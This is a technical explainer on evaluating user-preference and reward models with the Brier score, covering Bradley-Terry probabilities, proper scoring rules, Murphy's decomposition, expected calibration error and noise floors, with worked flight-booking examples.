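# The Brier Score for User-Preference Models: Calibration, Training Progress and Ranking Metrics

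## What is a user-preference model, and how is its Brier score computed?

A user-preference model estimates how likely a person is to choose each of several options, such as flights, films or chatbot answers. For example, it might estimate a 70% chance that a traveller takes a direct flight and a 30% chance that she takes a cheaper one with a stop. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual choices, so lower is better.

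The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried that forecasters facing an arbitrary grading system would "hedge" by issuing whatever forecast scored well instead of the one they believed. He wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to hedge. The same worry applies to preference models, because developers tune a model towards whatever score they pick.

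### Learning by asking

Many preference models learn in a loop. The system shows the user two options, updates its model based on the user's choice, and then selects the next pair. Zhou and Biyik (2026) run this loop for 60 rounds per task in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. The options are short recordings of behaviour from simulated robots and mazes, and the "user" in the main experiments is a program that usually picks the recording with the higher true reward. *On Preference Learning Based on Sequential Bayesian Optimization with Pairwise Comparison* (2021) describes a toy version with 30 interactions with a simulated user whose tastes are defined by two numbers. The experiment is repeated ten times, with new tastes each time. Simulated users are useful because the experimenter knows their true preferences.

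A system that acts on the user's behalf needs probabilities, whereas an order of preference is enough for one that only shows a list with the likely favourite on top. Suppose an assistant can book one of two flights without asking. A right booking saves the user 5 minutes, and a wrong one takes her 40 minutes to undo. If p is the probability that the booking is right, booking saves time on average only if 5p > 40(1 − p), or p is above about 0.89. A model that gives the direct flight 55% and a model that gives it 95% rank the two flights in the same order, but the assistant should ask the user in the first case and book in the second.

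Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) works through this kind of problem with LookOut, an email assistant that had to decide when to offer help scheduling a meeting. His principle, which Mutlu quotes in a university lecture on the timing of such systems, is that ideal action under uncertainty means "balancing the expected costs and benefits of taking actions". Calculating an expected cost requires the probability of each outcome, which a ranking alone doesn't provide.

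### From scores to probabilities

The usual source of the probabilities is the Bradley-Terry model. Each option has a number, its score, and the probability of choosing A over B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's score:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The logistic function converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the direct flight has a score of 1.35 and the cheaper one 0.50, the difference is 0.85, e^−0.85 is about 0.43, and the probability that the user prefers the direct flight is 1/(1 + 0.43), or about 0.70. Equal scores give 0.5. Koyejo points out in *Human Preference Models* that only differences matter, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing. Tripling both scores keeps their order but raises the probability from 0.70 to 0.93, which changes the Brier score but not a ranking metric, since that depends only on order.

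For three or more options the formula becomes P(i) = e^(s_i) / Σ e^(s_j), with the sum running over all the options on offer.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the model through work on taste tests, where people judge more easily when they have only a few samples to compare. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) traces the formula to Zermelo, who seems to have first proposed it in 1929, for chess. The original version gives each item a positive "worth", and the probability that A is preferred to B is A's worth divided by the sum of the two worths. Using the logarithm of each worth as the item's score gives the logistic form.

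Bradley fits the model to 372 comparisons among four variations of one product. The fitted worths of variations 1 to 4 are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. The model predicts that variation 2 will be preferred to variation 1 with probability 0.519/(0.519 + 0.108), or 0.83. The tasters picked variation 2 in 112 of 140 such comparisons, or 0.80. No taster compared variations 3 and 4, but the model still gives variation 3 a 0.62 probability of being preferred. Predicting untested pairs is the model's main attraction, but also its main risk, because it relies on the assumption that a single number per option captures the person's taste. Bradley reports that this assumption usually held up well in food and consumer testing. Where it failed, one of the samples often had a characteristic the others lacked.

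A preference model also depends on whose judgments it is fitted to. In another of Bradley's examples, two judges compared roast pork from hogs on three diets. From the fitted worths, the probability of preferring diet 2 to diet 1 is 0.90 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Pooling their judgments gives 0.63, which describes neither judge well. Reward models, the preference models that developers use to train AI systems, commonly pool people's judgments in this way. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes how they apply the same formula to two answers to a prompt, using scores from a neural network.

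Developers normally find the scores by maximum likelihood: they search for the scores under which the recorded choices would have been most probable. In practice this means minimising the average of −log(probability given to the chosen option), a quantity that goes by the names log loss and cross-entropy. When choices arrive one at a time, Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, gives a simple update:

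s_A ← s_A + η(y − p)

s_B ← s_B − η(y − p)

Here p is the predicted probability of A, y is 1 if the user picked A and 0 if she picked B, and η is a step size that the developer sets. In the flight example, with η at 0.5, if the traveller books the direct flight, the scores move to 1.50 and 0.35, and the probability rises from 0.70 to 0.76. If she books the cheaper one, the scores move to 1.00 and 0.85, and the probability drops to 0.54. A surprising choice shifts the model more than an expected one. The Elo rating system in chess uses the same rule.

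### The Brier score by hand

With p and y as above, the Brier score over n choices is

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − y)²

Here are five choices by one user:

| Choice | Predicted probability of A (p) | User picked | y | (p − y)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | A | 1 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.90 | A | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.60 | B | 0 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.20 | B | 0 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.80 | B | 0 | 0.64 |

The squares add up to 1.14, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.228. More than half of the total comes from choice 5, where the model gave A an 80% chance and the user chose B. Without that row the score would be 0.125, so five choices are far too few to judge a model by. Swapping the labels A and B doesn't change the score, because p becomes 1 − p, y becomes 1 − y, and the square stays the same. Each entry in the last column is the square of the probability the model gave to the option the user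 turned down.

Scores range from 0, for a model that is certain and correct every time, to 1, for one that is certain and wrong every time. A model that always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever the user does, because its prediction is always 0.5 away from the outcome and 0.5 squared is 0.25. The 0.228 in the table is only a little better than this baseline, which needs no information about the user. A score above 0.25 is worse than answering 50% every time.

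Published Brier scores use more than one scale. Brier summed the squared gaps over all possible outcomes, such as rain and no rain. With two outcomes, the gaps are always equal in size, so his score is exactly double the one above and runs from 0 to 2. His ten example forecasts scored 0.19, which would be 0.095 on the table's scale.

The sum over outcomes is still what one needs for three or more options. For a single choice among K options it is

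Σ (p_j − y_j)²

where y_j is 1 for the option the user picked and 0 for the others. If a model gives three options 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the user picks the second, the result is 0.25 + 0.49 + 0.04 = 0.78. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, who study how to divide a limited budget of human feedback among many people, take half of this sum. The halved form stays between 0 and 1 for any number of options, and for two options it equals (p − y)². In the example it gives 0.39.

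The score of a model with no information also depends on the number of options. Assigning equal probabilities to K options gives a halved score of (1 − 1/K)/2, which is 0.25 for two options, 0.33 for three and 0.40 for five. A score of 0.30 is therefore worse than this baseline on two-option questions but better than it on five-option ones.

### Why the true probability is the best forecast

Brier wanted a score that gives forecasters no reason to hedge, and this idea now has a precise definition. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard definition.

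For the Brier score the proof takes a few lines. In this proof, let p be the *true* probability that the user picks A, and let q be the model's forecast. With probability p the user picks A and the loss is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p she picks B and the loss is q². So

expected loss = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= p − 2pq + q²

= p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The quantity p(1 − p) depends only on how variable the user's choices are, so no forecast can change it. The other quantity, (q − p)², is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the true probability is the unique best forecast. Ding and colleagues rely on the same identity when they use Brier loss to judge the quality of preference labels.

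Suppose the user picks A 70% of the time. If a model always gives A a probability of 0.7, its average Brier score is 0.21, where lower is better. The average is 0.25 if the model forecasts either 0.5 or 0.9, and 0.30 if it forecasts 1.

Some reasonable-looking scores fail this test. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) describes systems that question a user and then predict the user's answers to new questions. It scores them by the average probability they gave to the answer the user preferred. There was good reason to use probabilities, since some preferences are impossible to guess and a count of right and wrong guesses would discard the model's uncertainty. But the expected value of this measure is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is a straight line in q, so the best score always comes from a forecast of 0 or 1. For the user who picks A 70% of the time, an honest 0.7 earns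 0.58 and a false claim of certainty earns 0.70. Tuning a model to this measure would therefore train it to exaggerate. Even when used only for evaluation, the measure can favour the more overconfident of two models, a problem the Brier score avoids by squaring the gap between forecast and outcome.

### Confident errors: Brier score and log loss

Log loss, the quantity developers minimise in training, is also strictly proper. scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* lists both log loss and the Brier score among the popular choices for yes/no outcomes. They differ in how they penalise predictions that are confident and wrong.

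| Probability given to the option the user chose | Brier loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite |

Even sites for human forecasters use different scoring rules. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

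For preference models, the difference is likely to matter early in the loop, when the system has seen few choices. Bradley notes that in small experiments, if the tasters always prefer certain items to certain others, the fitted worth of the losing items goes to zero. The model then predicts with complete certainty that they will lose again. A handful of rounds with a new user could easily produce this. If the user later picks an option the model gave zero probability, perhaps by accident, the log loss for that choice is infinite, and so is the average, however good the other predictions are. The Brier loss for that choice is 1, so over 100 choices it adds 0.01 to the average. Developers can keep the scores finite by penalizing large values, as the Stanford slides recommend when data are scarce, but a few confident wrong predictions can still dominate the log loss.

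Because the Brier loss cannot exceed 1, it is almost the same for a wrong forecast of 99% (0.980) as for a wrong forecast of 99.99% (0.9998). The log loss doubles between the same two forecasts, from 4.6 to 9.2. The difference between 99% and 99.99% matters if an assistant takes irreversible steps only at 99.99%.

Log loss also seems better for training. Its correction after each choice is proportional to y − p, so it is largest when the model was confidently wrong. With Brier loss, the correction is proportional to (y − p)p(1 − p), which shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1, so a model would learn little from its worst mistakes. This is a decent reason to fit a model with log loss and check it with the Brier score. Zhou and Biyik do roughly that, building their models on the Bradley-Terry likelihood and reporting Brier scores as a check on the predicted probabilities.

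### Calibration and held-out choices

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the choices it predicts at 70% occur. Brier's paper contains an early example of poor calibration. He sorted 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability. It rained half the time when the forecast was 80% or higher, 40% of the time when it was between 60% and 79%, and 7% of the time when it was below 20%. Rain was more frequent when the forecast was higher, but the high forecasts were much too high, and Brier suggested that the forecaster adjust his scale. A preference model with the same fault would lead the assistant to book far too many flights without asking. The Brier score depends on both calibration and how well the predictions separate likely choices from unlikely ones.

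Any such check needs choices the model wasn't trained on. A flexible enough model can fit its training choices almost perfectly, including their random quirks, so its Brier score on them would be close to zero even if it had learned little about the user's tastes. Developers therefore set aside some choices, called held-out choices, and use them only for testing. The Stanford slides suggest training on 80% of the comparisons and testing on the other 20%. The split is by comparison, not by item, so an item in the test can also have appeared in training, which gives the model some basis for scoring it.

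What a test can show depends on which data the developer holds out. Ding and colleagues test their trained models in two ways, using simulated people described to the model in written profiles. In their Africa collection, one test uses 154 new comparisons for each of 77 people who appeared in training, to measure how well the model predicts new choices by people it has data on. The other test uses 182 comparisons for each of 43 people who did not appear in training, which is harder because the model has only their profiles. For an assistant that serves a single user, the relevant test is on new choices by that user.

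## Does a low Brier score mean that the model is calibrated?

A low Brier score does not mean that the model is calibrated. A badly calibrated model can get a low score if it separates likely choices from unlikely ones well, and a perfectly calibrated model can score no better than one that always predicts 50%. The score also depends on the choices themselves, which differ between users and datasets.

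### Murphy's decomposition

In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), Murphy separated these influences by splitting the score into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, the developer puts all choices with the same predicted probability into one group. Let n_k be the number of choices in group k, p_k the prediction they share, and f_k the fraction of them in which the user picked A. Let ȳ be the fraction in which she picked A over all n choices. Then

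reliability = (1/n) Σ n_k (p_k − f_k)²

resolution = (1/n) Σ n_k (f_k − ȳ)²

uncertainty = ȳ(1 − ȳ)

Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite the name, a *high* value is bad and a calibrated model has a value of zero. Resolution measures how far the frequencies in the groups differ from the overall frequency. It is subtracted because higher resolution is better. Uncertainty depends only on the user's choices. It is 0.25 if she picks A half the time and 0 if she always picks A.

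Here is an example with 20 choices:

| Predicted probability of A | Choices | User picked A | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 4 | 0.4 |

The user picked A in 10 of the 20 choices, so ȳ is 0.5, and

reliability = ½(0.8 − 0.6)² + ½(0.4 − 0.4)² = 0.02

resolution = ½(0.6 − 0.5)² + ½(0.4 − 0.5)² = 0.01

uncertainty = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

The Brier score is 0.02 − 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26, which is worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The forecasts contained some information, since the user picked A more often when the forecast was higher, but the model's overconfidence at 0.8 raised the score by more than that information lowered it.

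Murphy's derivation was long. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a much shorter one, which also makes the terms easier to interpret. Score the same 20 choices three times:

- With the model's own forecasts, the score is 0.26.
- With each forecast replaced by the observed frequency in its group (0.6 and 0.4), it is 0.24.
- With the overall frequency of 0.5 as the forecast for every choice, it is 0.25.

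Reliability is 0.26 − 0.24 = 0.02, which is how much relabelling the model's predictions would lower its Brier score. Resolution is 0.25 − 0.24 = 0.01, which is how much the relabelled predictions would beat a forecast that ignores the differences between choices. Uncertainty is that forecast's score, 0.25.

Resolution doesn't depend on whether the model's predictions point in the right direction. Suppose a model gives A a 90% chance on ten choices where the user picks A once, and a 10% chance on ten choices where she picks A nine times. Its resolution is high, at 0.16, because its predictions separate the choices where she usually picks A from those where she usually doesn't. But the predictions are reversed, so its reliability term is 0.64 and its Brier score is 0.73.

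### Calibrated but useless, and useful but miscalibrated

A model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated for a user who picks A half the time. Its reliability and resolution are both zero, and its Brier score is 0.25. Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out more generally, in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, that calibration alone cannot distinguish a model that always predicts the average from one that predicts every true probability, because both are perfectly calibrated.

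Suppose a second model predicts 20 choices by the same user. For ten of them it gives A a probability of 95%, and she picks A in eight. For the other ten it gives A 5%, and she picks A in two. Every prediction is 15 percentage points too extreme, so the reliability term is 0.0225. Resolution is 0.09, so the Brier score is 0.0225 − 0.09 + 0.25, or about 0.18. This is much better than the first model's score, even though the second model is less calibrated.

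Whether the second model is better depends on how it is used. If the system only puts the likely favourite at the top of a list, the second model is clearly better, because it gets 16 of the 20 right, while the first model gives no favourite at all. But the flight-booking assistant books without asking when the predicted probability is above about 0.89, so with the second model it would book all 20 flights. It would save 5 minutes on each of the 16 right bookings and lose 40 on each of the 4 wrong ones, a net loss of 80 minutes. With the 50% model it would ask every time and lose nothing. The second model therefore makes the worse assistant, despite its lower Brier score. If the developer relabelled its 95% predictions as 80% and its 5% predictions as 20%, the assistant would ask every time with this model too, and the model's Brier score would fall to 0.16.

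The opposite error, improving calibration at the expense of everything else, occurs with real models. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, looks at seven image classifiers and several methods of recalibrating them. One is histogram binning, which sorts predictions into bins and replaces each with the observed frequency in its bin. Another is isotonic regression, which fits the best curve that never decreases, so that a higher original prediction never gets a lower new one. These are averages for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with the score and its terms multiplied by 100:

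| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 0.063 | 8.282 | 9 | 0.781 | 95.1% |
| Histogram binning | 0.009 | 7.177 | 9 | 1.832 | 89.0% |
| Smoothed isotonic regression | 0.047 | 8.283 | 9 | 0.764 | 95.0% |

Histogram binning removed most of the miscalibration, but it more than doubled the Brier score and the number of misclassified pictures. Gupta and Ramdas, whose experiment Resin reanalysed, had judged the methods by calibration error alone and ranked this one best. The smoothed isotonic method improved calibration less but lost no resolution, and it had the best Brier score. The experiment involved image recognition, not preferences, and this version of histogram binning also produced ten probabilities for each picture that did not add up to one. Still, a developer who recalibrates a preference model should check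 that the Brier score improved too.

### Five misreadings

*On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models* (Hoessly, 2025) lists five common mistakes in medical research, where y is 1 if the patient has the condition, and illustrates them with simulations. Each run assigns a true probability to each of 300 or 1,000 simulated patients, draws each patient's outcome with that probability, and scores a set of predictions. Most results use 5,000 runs per setting. In some settings, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In others, they come from models of osteoporosis (7% of people) and smoking (26%) fitted to US health survey data. Nothing in the set-up is specific to medicine, so it applies equally to a user's choices.

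1. *A score of 0 means a perfect model, and a perfect model scores 0.* With evenly spread true probabilities, a model that knew all of them scored about 0.167, its noise floor. A score of 0 requires predictions of exactly 0% or 100% that all come true, which Hoessly regards as a possible sign of overfitting or an error.

2. *The model with the lower score is better.* An osteoporosis model with 10 percentage points added to every prediction scored 0.064, while a perfect smoking model scored 0.168. The flawed model had the easier task, because most people's risk of osteoporosis is close to zero. Similarly, a poor model of a traveller who nearly always flies direct can outscore an excellent model of one who keeps changing her mind.

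3. *A low score indicates good calibration.* Hoessly took perfect predictions and spoiled them in two ways. Adding 0.1 to every prediction gave a Brier score of 0.176. Adding or subtracting 0.1 at random also gave 0.176. But the average prediction was 0.095 above the observed frequency in the first case and equal to it in the second.

4. *A score close to ȳ(1 − ȳ) means the model is useless.* This is the score for predicting the overall frequency every time. If the true probabilities are all close to that frequency, even a perfect model can't do much better. In the osteoporosis setting, perfect predictions beat it by only about 0.01.

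5. *Reasonable predictions can't score worse than ȳ(1 − ȳ).* With 300 cases and true probabilities between 0 and 0.2, perfect predictions did so in 6% of runs, purely by chance.

Murphy's terms explain the third result. Adding 0.1 to every prediction keeps the same choices grouped together but makes each group's prediction too high, so almost all of the increase in the Brier score comes from worse reliability. Random errors of 0.1 in both directions put choices with different true probabilities in the same group. Away from the ends of the scale, each group's prediction still matches its average true probability, so most of the increase comes from lower resolution. The expected Brier score rises by the square of the error whatever its direction, so the score alone doesn't show which fault a model has. A developer can fix the first fault by subtracting 0.1, but fixing the second requires better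 predictions.

Even on the same data, the model with the lower score may be the one a person would trust less. Hoessly repeats an example of an event with a true probability of 10%. A model that gives it 0% has an expected score of 0.10, while one that gives it 25% has an expected score of 0.1125. The 0% forecast is closer to the true probability, but it treats as impossible something that happens one time in ten, so an assistant that relied on it would never check with the user.

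The fifth mistake is especially easy to make with preference models, because a single user will rarely answer even 300 test questions.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram is the most direct way to check calibration. The developer sorts the held-out predictions into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plots one point per bin, with the average prediction on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. If the model is calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. Brier did the same check with a table of 85 rain forecasts. *RewardUQ* describes the typical patterns for reward models. An overconfident model produces a line flatter than the diagonal. For example, choices predicted at 90% might occur 75% of the time, and those predicted at 10% might occur 25% of the time. An underconfident model produces an S-shaped curve.

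Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = (1/n) Σ n_k |p_k − f_k|

where k now runs over the bins and p_k is the average prediction in bin k. This is the same as Murphy's reliability term except that it uses the size of each gap instead of its square. In the example with predictions of 0.8 and 0.4, ECE is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0 = 0.10. On average the predictions are 10 percentage points off, which is easier to interpret than a reliability term of 0.02.

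ECE also limits how much people can lose by trusting a model's probabilities. Gopalan and Hu prove that if a model is perfectly calibrated, anyone who takes its probabilities at face value makes the best decisions possible for someone who knows only those probabilities. If it isn't, they show that the average loss from trusting it is at most twice the ECE, multiplied by the difference between the best and worst payoffs. For the overconfident flight model, ECE is 0.15 and the payoffs range from −40 to 5 minutes, so the average loss is at most 2 × 0.15 × 45 = 13.5 minutes per choice. The actual loss was 4 minutes. This bound is loose, but it holds for any decision, including ones the developer didn't anticipate.

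As a measure of model quality, though, ECE has several faults.

**ECE rewards uninformative models.** ECE is not a proper scoring rule. *JUCAL* (2026) describes an "absurd" modification that exploits this by keeping the model's favourite option for each question but replacing its probability with the model's overall accuracy. A preference model that picks the right option 70% of the time would then report 70% for every favourite. Its ECE would be zero and its accuracy unchanged, but the assistant could no longer tell a safe booking from a risky one. The Brier score would reflect the lost information because resolution would fall.

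**Measured calibration error can depend on the bins.** In an extreme case from Gopalan and Hu, a user always picks B on one question and A on another, and the two questions are equally common. A model that gives A a probability of 0.5 on both has an ECE of zero. If the predictions shift to 0.499 and 0.501 respectively, the exact ECE jumps to 0.499, because the user never picks A when the prediction is 0.499 and always does when it is 0.501. The Brier score hardly changes, from 0.250 to 0.249. Binned ECE depends on whether the number of equal-width bins is odd or even. With three, both predictions fall in the middle bin and ECE is zero. With two, the boundary at 0.5 separates them and ECE is 0.499. A new user's model is likely to produce many predictions near 50%, so with an even number of bins, small changes in its predictions could change ECE sharply.

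**Errors within a bin can cancel.** Suppose a bin from 0.6 to 0.8 contains equal numbers of predictions at 0.62 and 0.78. If the user picks A in 78% of the first group and 62% of the second, the average prediction and the observed frequency are both 0.70, so the bin contributes nothing to ECE. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) explains that binned ECE measures the calibration error of a simplified model that gives one probability per bin, and that no method can reliably estimate the unbinned error from a finite sample without further assumptions.

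**Small samples inflate ECE.** According to *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026), binned ECE is a biased estimate of the true error, and the bias depends strongly on the number of bins. The bias arises partly because chance deviations in both directions count as errors. Suppose a bin holds five choices with a true probability of 0.5, and the model correctly predicts 0.5. The observed frequency can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so the average gap is 0.19 even though the predictions are correct. With 100 choices in the bin, the average gap is about 0.04. A developer with 60 test choices and ten bins has about six choices per bin, so a high ECE would be very weak evidence of miscalibration.

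Binning affects Murphy's terms too. They add up to the Brier score exactly only if all the predictions in a bin are identical. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, 2008) shows that otherwise two more terms are needed, one for the variance of the forecasts within each bin and one for their covariance with the outcomes. In 4,928 forecasts of sea temperature with a Brier score of 0.19, leaving these terms out made the sum up to 25% too large when there were few bins. Both reliability and resolution rose with the number of bins, so a paper that reports either should also report the number of bins. Siegert's score differences add up to the Brier score by construction, but they still depend on how the developer recalibrates the forecasts.

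Resin avoids the problem by calculating the terms from an isotonic regression, so the data determine the groups. Gopalan and Hu discuss smooth calibration error, which changes only slightly when the predictions do. It is the largest possible average of (y − p) times a weight, where each prediction has a weight between −1 and 1. The weights must change gradually with the prediction, so 0.499 and 0.501 must get almost the same weight. Without that restriction, the result would be exactly ECE. In the two-question example, smooth calibration error is about 0.0005, while ECE is 0.499.

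### When to report both

The Brier score is enough to tell which of two models better predicts the same held-out choices, provided there are enough choices to rule out luck. ECE should never be the only measure, because a model with no information about the user can get a perfect ECE.

When a system acts on the probabilities, a calibration measure should accompany the Brier score. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using process reward models, which grade the intermediate steps of a language model's reasoning. The scores from these models can serve as the probability that continuing from a given step will lead to a correct answer. Only the order of the scores matters for choosing the most promising of several partial solutions, but the probability itself matters for deciding how many attempts to make, because if each independent attempt succeeds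 with probability p, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. To reach a 95% chance of success, 5 attempts are enough if p is 0.5, but it takes 14 if p is 0.2. A system that relied on a forecast of 0.5 when the true probability was 0.2 would stop after 5 attempts and succeed only 67% of the time. Park and colleagues found that even the best process reward models often overestimate the chance of success, especially on hard problems. They use both the Brier score and ECE, noting that a perfectly calibrated model usually has a Brier score above zero and that a model whose predictions have collapsed to the average can have a good ECE.

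Reporting both also helps the developer see why a score changed. If reliability got worse, relabelling the probabilities may be enough to fix it. If resolution fell, the model has become worse at telling choices apart, and relabelling won't help. For a single user with few test choices, I would put more weight on the Brier score and treat the diagram as a rough check for large errors.

### If the winner always comes first

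Preference datasets often store each comparison as a chosen option followed by a rejected one. If the developer takes p to be the probability of the first option, then y is 1 in every row. The Brier score is still correct, since each row's squared error is the same whichever option comes first. But in the decomposition, the overall frequency ȳ and the observed frequency in every group are all 1, so uncertainty and resolution are both zero. The reliability term therefore equals the whole score, and even a perfectly calibrated model appears badly miscalibrated.

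Suppose a model gives its favourite an 80% chance in each of ten comparisons, and the user picks the favourite in eight. The model is perfectly calibrated. But if the chosen option is always listed first, eight rows have a prediction of 0.8 and two have a prediction of 0.2, all with y = 1, so the model looks miscalibrated. Adding each comparison again in reverse order, with a prediction of 1 − p and a label of 0, corrects this. Eight of the ten rows with a prediction of 0.8 then have y = 1, as do two of the ten rows with a prediction of 0.2.

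| | Chosen option always first | Both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.16 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.09 |
| Uncertainty | 0 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| ECE | 0.32 | 0 |

*RewardUQ* calculates all its calibration measures on a doubled set of this kind, so its reliability diagrams are symmetric around the point (0.5, 0.5). If choices predicted at 80% occur 75% of the time, those predicted at 20% must occur 25% of the time.

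The Brier score stays the same when the two answers are swapped only if the model is symmetric, that is, if its probabilities for A over B and for B over A add up to one. Bradley-Terry models are always symmetric because they calculate probabilities from score differences. A language model that reads two answers and picks one might not be symmetric if it tends to favour the first answer. In that case, the developer has to run the model on both orders instead of using 1 − p for the reversed order, and the Brier score may change.

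Adding reversed pairs fixes ȳ at 0.5 and uncertainty at 0.25 for every user, however predictable her choices are. If her choices are erratic, even an ideal model will have low resolution. Adding reversed pairs also doubles the number of rows without adding any evidence, so if a user made 500 comparisons, a margin of error based on 1,000 would be too narrow.

### More than two options

With three or more options, a model can be calibrated in one sense and not in another. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, define several kinds of calibration for models that give a probability to every possible order of the options:

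- *Full-rank calibration*: whenever the model predicts a particular set of probabilities for all the orders, each order occurs as often as predicted.
- *Pairwise calibration*: the same holds for the order of any two options, ignoring the others. If the model gives A over B a probability of 70%, the user ranks A above B 70% of the time.
- *Top-k calibration*: the same holds for which options take the first k places, in order. Top-1 calibration concerns only the favourite.

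Thies and colleagues define sub-k calibration as calibration for any k of the options, so pairwise calibration is the case where k = 2. They also define a weaker version of full-rank calibration, called "rankwise", which is checked one order at a time. The check pools all the occasions on which the model gave that order the same probability, even if the rest of the forecast differed, so errors on different occasions can cancel.

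Full-rank calibration implies all the others, but pairwise and top-k calibration don't imply it, or in general each other. Thies and colleagues show this with small examples. In the following table, which combines two of them, the user is equally likely to rank three flights in any of the six possible orders:

| Order | True probability | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
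| A, C, B | 1/6 | 1/12 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| B, C, A | 1/6 | 1/12 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| C, B, A | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 |

Model 1 gives the right probability for every pair. For example, A comes before B in the first, second and fifth rows, whose probabilities add up to 1/3 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/2. But it gives the order A, B, C twice its true probability. It also gets the favourite wrong, since it gives B a 1/6 chance of coming first instead of 1/3. Model 2 gets the favourite right, with 1/3 for each flight, but it gives A a 2/3 chance of beating B instead of 1/2.

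The same kind of failure can affect a model built on Bradley-Terry scores. Suppose the Model 1 column describes the *user*. A is the cheapest flight, C is the fastest, and B is in between. On some days she cares mostly about price and on others mostly about speed. She picks each flight in any pair 50% of the time, so a Bradley-Terry model would learn equal scores for all three, and its pairwise probabilities would be exactly right. But when all three flights are on offer, it would give B a 1/3 chance of being her favourite, and she would pick B only 1/6 of the time. A Brier score on pairs can't detect this error, but it shows up in the halved three-option score, where the model would average 0.333 and a model using her true probabilities would average 0.313.

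Thies and colleagues found a related problem in real rankings of films and German political parties. A method that trained a separate classifier for each pair of options was the best calibrated on pairs. When they converted its pairwise probabilities into one score per option, as Bradley-Terry requires, it became poorly calibrated.

Checking calibration on full rankings is rarely practical. Fifteen films have about 1.3 trillion possible orders, and the film dataset contains only 260 different ones, from 602 people. Almost every order gets a probability close to zero and almost never occurs, so ECE is close to zero whether or not the model is any good. Thies and colleagues recommend starting with pairs. If the pairwise ECE is high, say above 0.1, the model can't be calibrated on longer rankings either. If it is acceptable, the developer can move on to groups of three, and then to larger ones.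 For an assistant that books a single flight from a list, though, the natural check is top-1 calibration on lists as long as those it will choose from.

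## What is the lowest Brier score a preference model can reach?

The lowest expected Brier score is usually above zero, because people may answer the same question differently the second time. If a user picks A with probability p, even a model that predicts exactly p has an expected score of p(1 − p). The average of p(1 − p) over all the choices in a test is the noise floor, and no model can have a lower expected score.

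Suppose Ana and Ben each compare many pairs of flights. Ana picks the flight she favours 70% of the time, whatever the pair. Ben picks his favourite 90% of the time on half the pairs and 60% of the time on the rest. Their noise floors are

Ana: 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21

Ben: ½(0.9 × 0.1) + ½(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.165

Now suppose a model of Ana's choices scores 0.215 and a model of Ben's scores 0.18. Ana's model is better despite its higher score, because it is only 0.005 above her floor, while Ben's is 0.015 above his. This excess is the average squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities. Its square root gives the typical error, which is about 7 percentage points for Ana's model and 12 for Ben's. Raw Brier scores from different users or datasets therefore can't be compared.

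Datasets with the same overall frequency can still have different floors, so matching on frequency doesn't make their Brier scores comparable. In two of Hoessly's simulations, the event happened about half the time. In the first, the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and predictions with random errors of up to 0.2 scored 0.179. In the second, the true probabilities were closer to 50%, and even perfect predictions scored worse, at 0.200. Preference datasets that include each pair in both orders always have an overall frequency of 50%, yet their floors can be anywhere from 0 to 0.25.

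The floor is an expected value, so a model can score below it by luck. With 100 test choices, a perfect model of Ana would typically score about 0.02 above or below her floor of 0.21. That difference is nearly four times the gap between her model's score and the floor.

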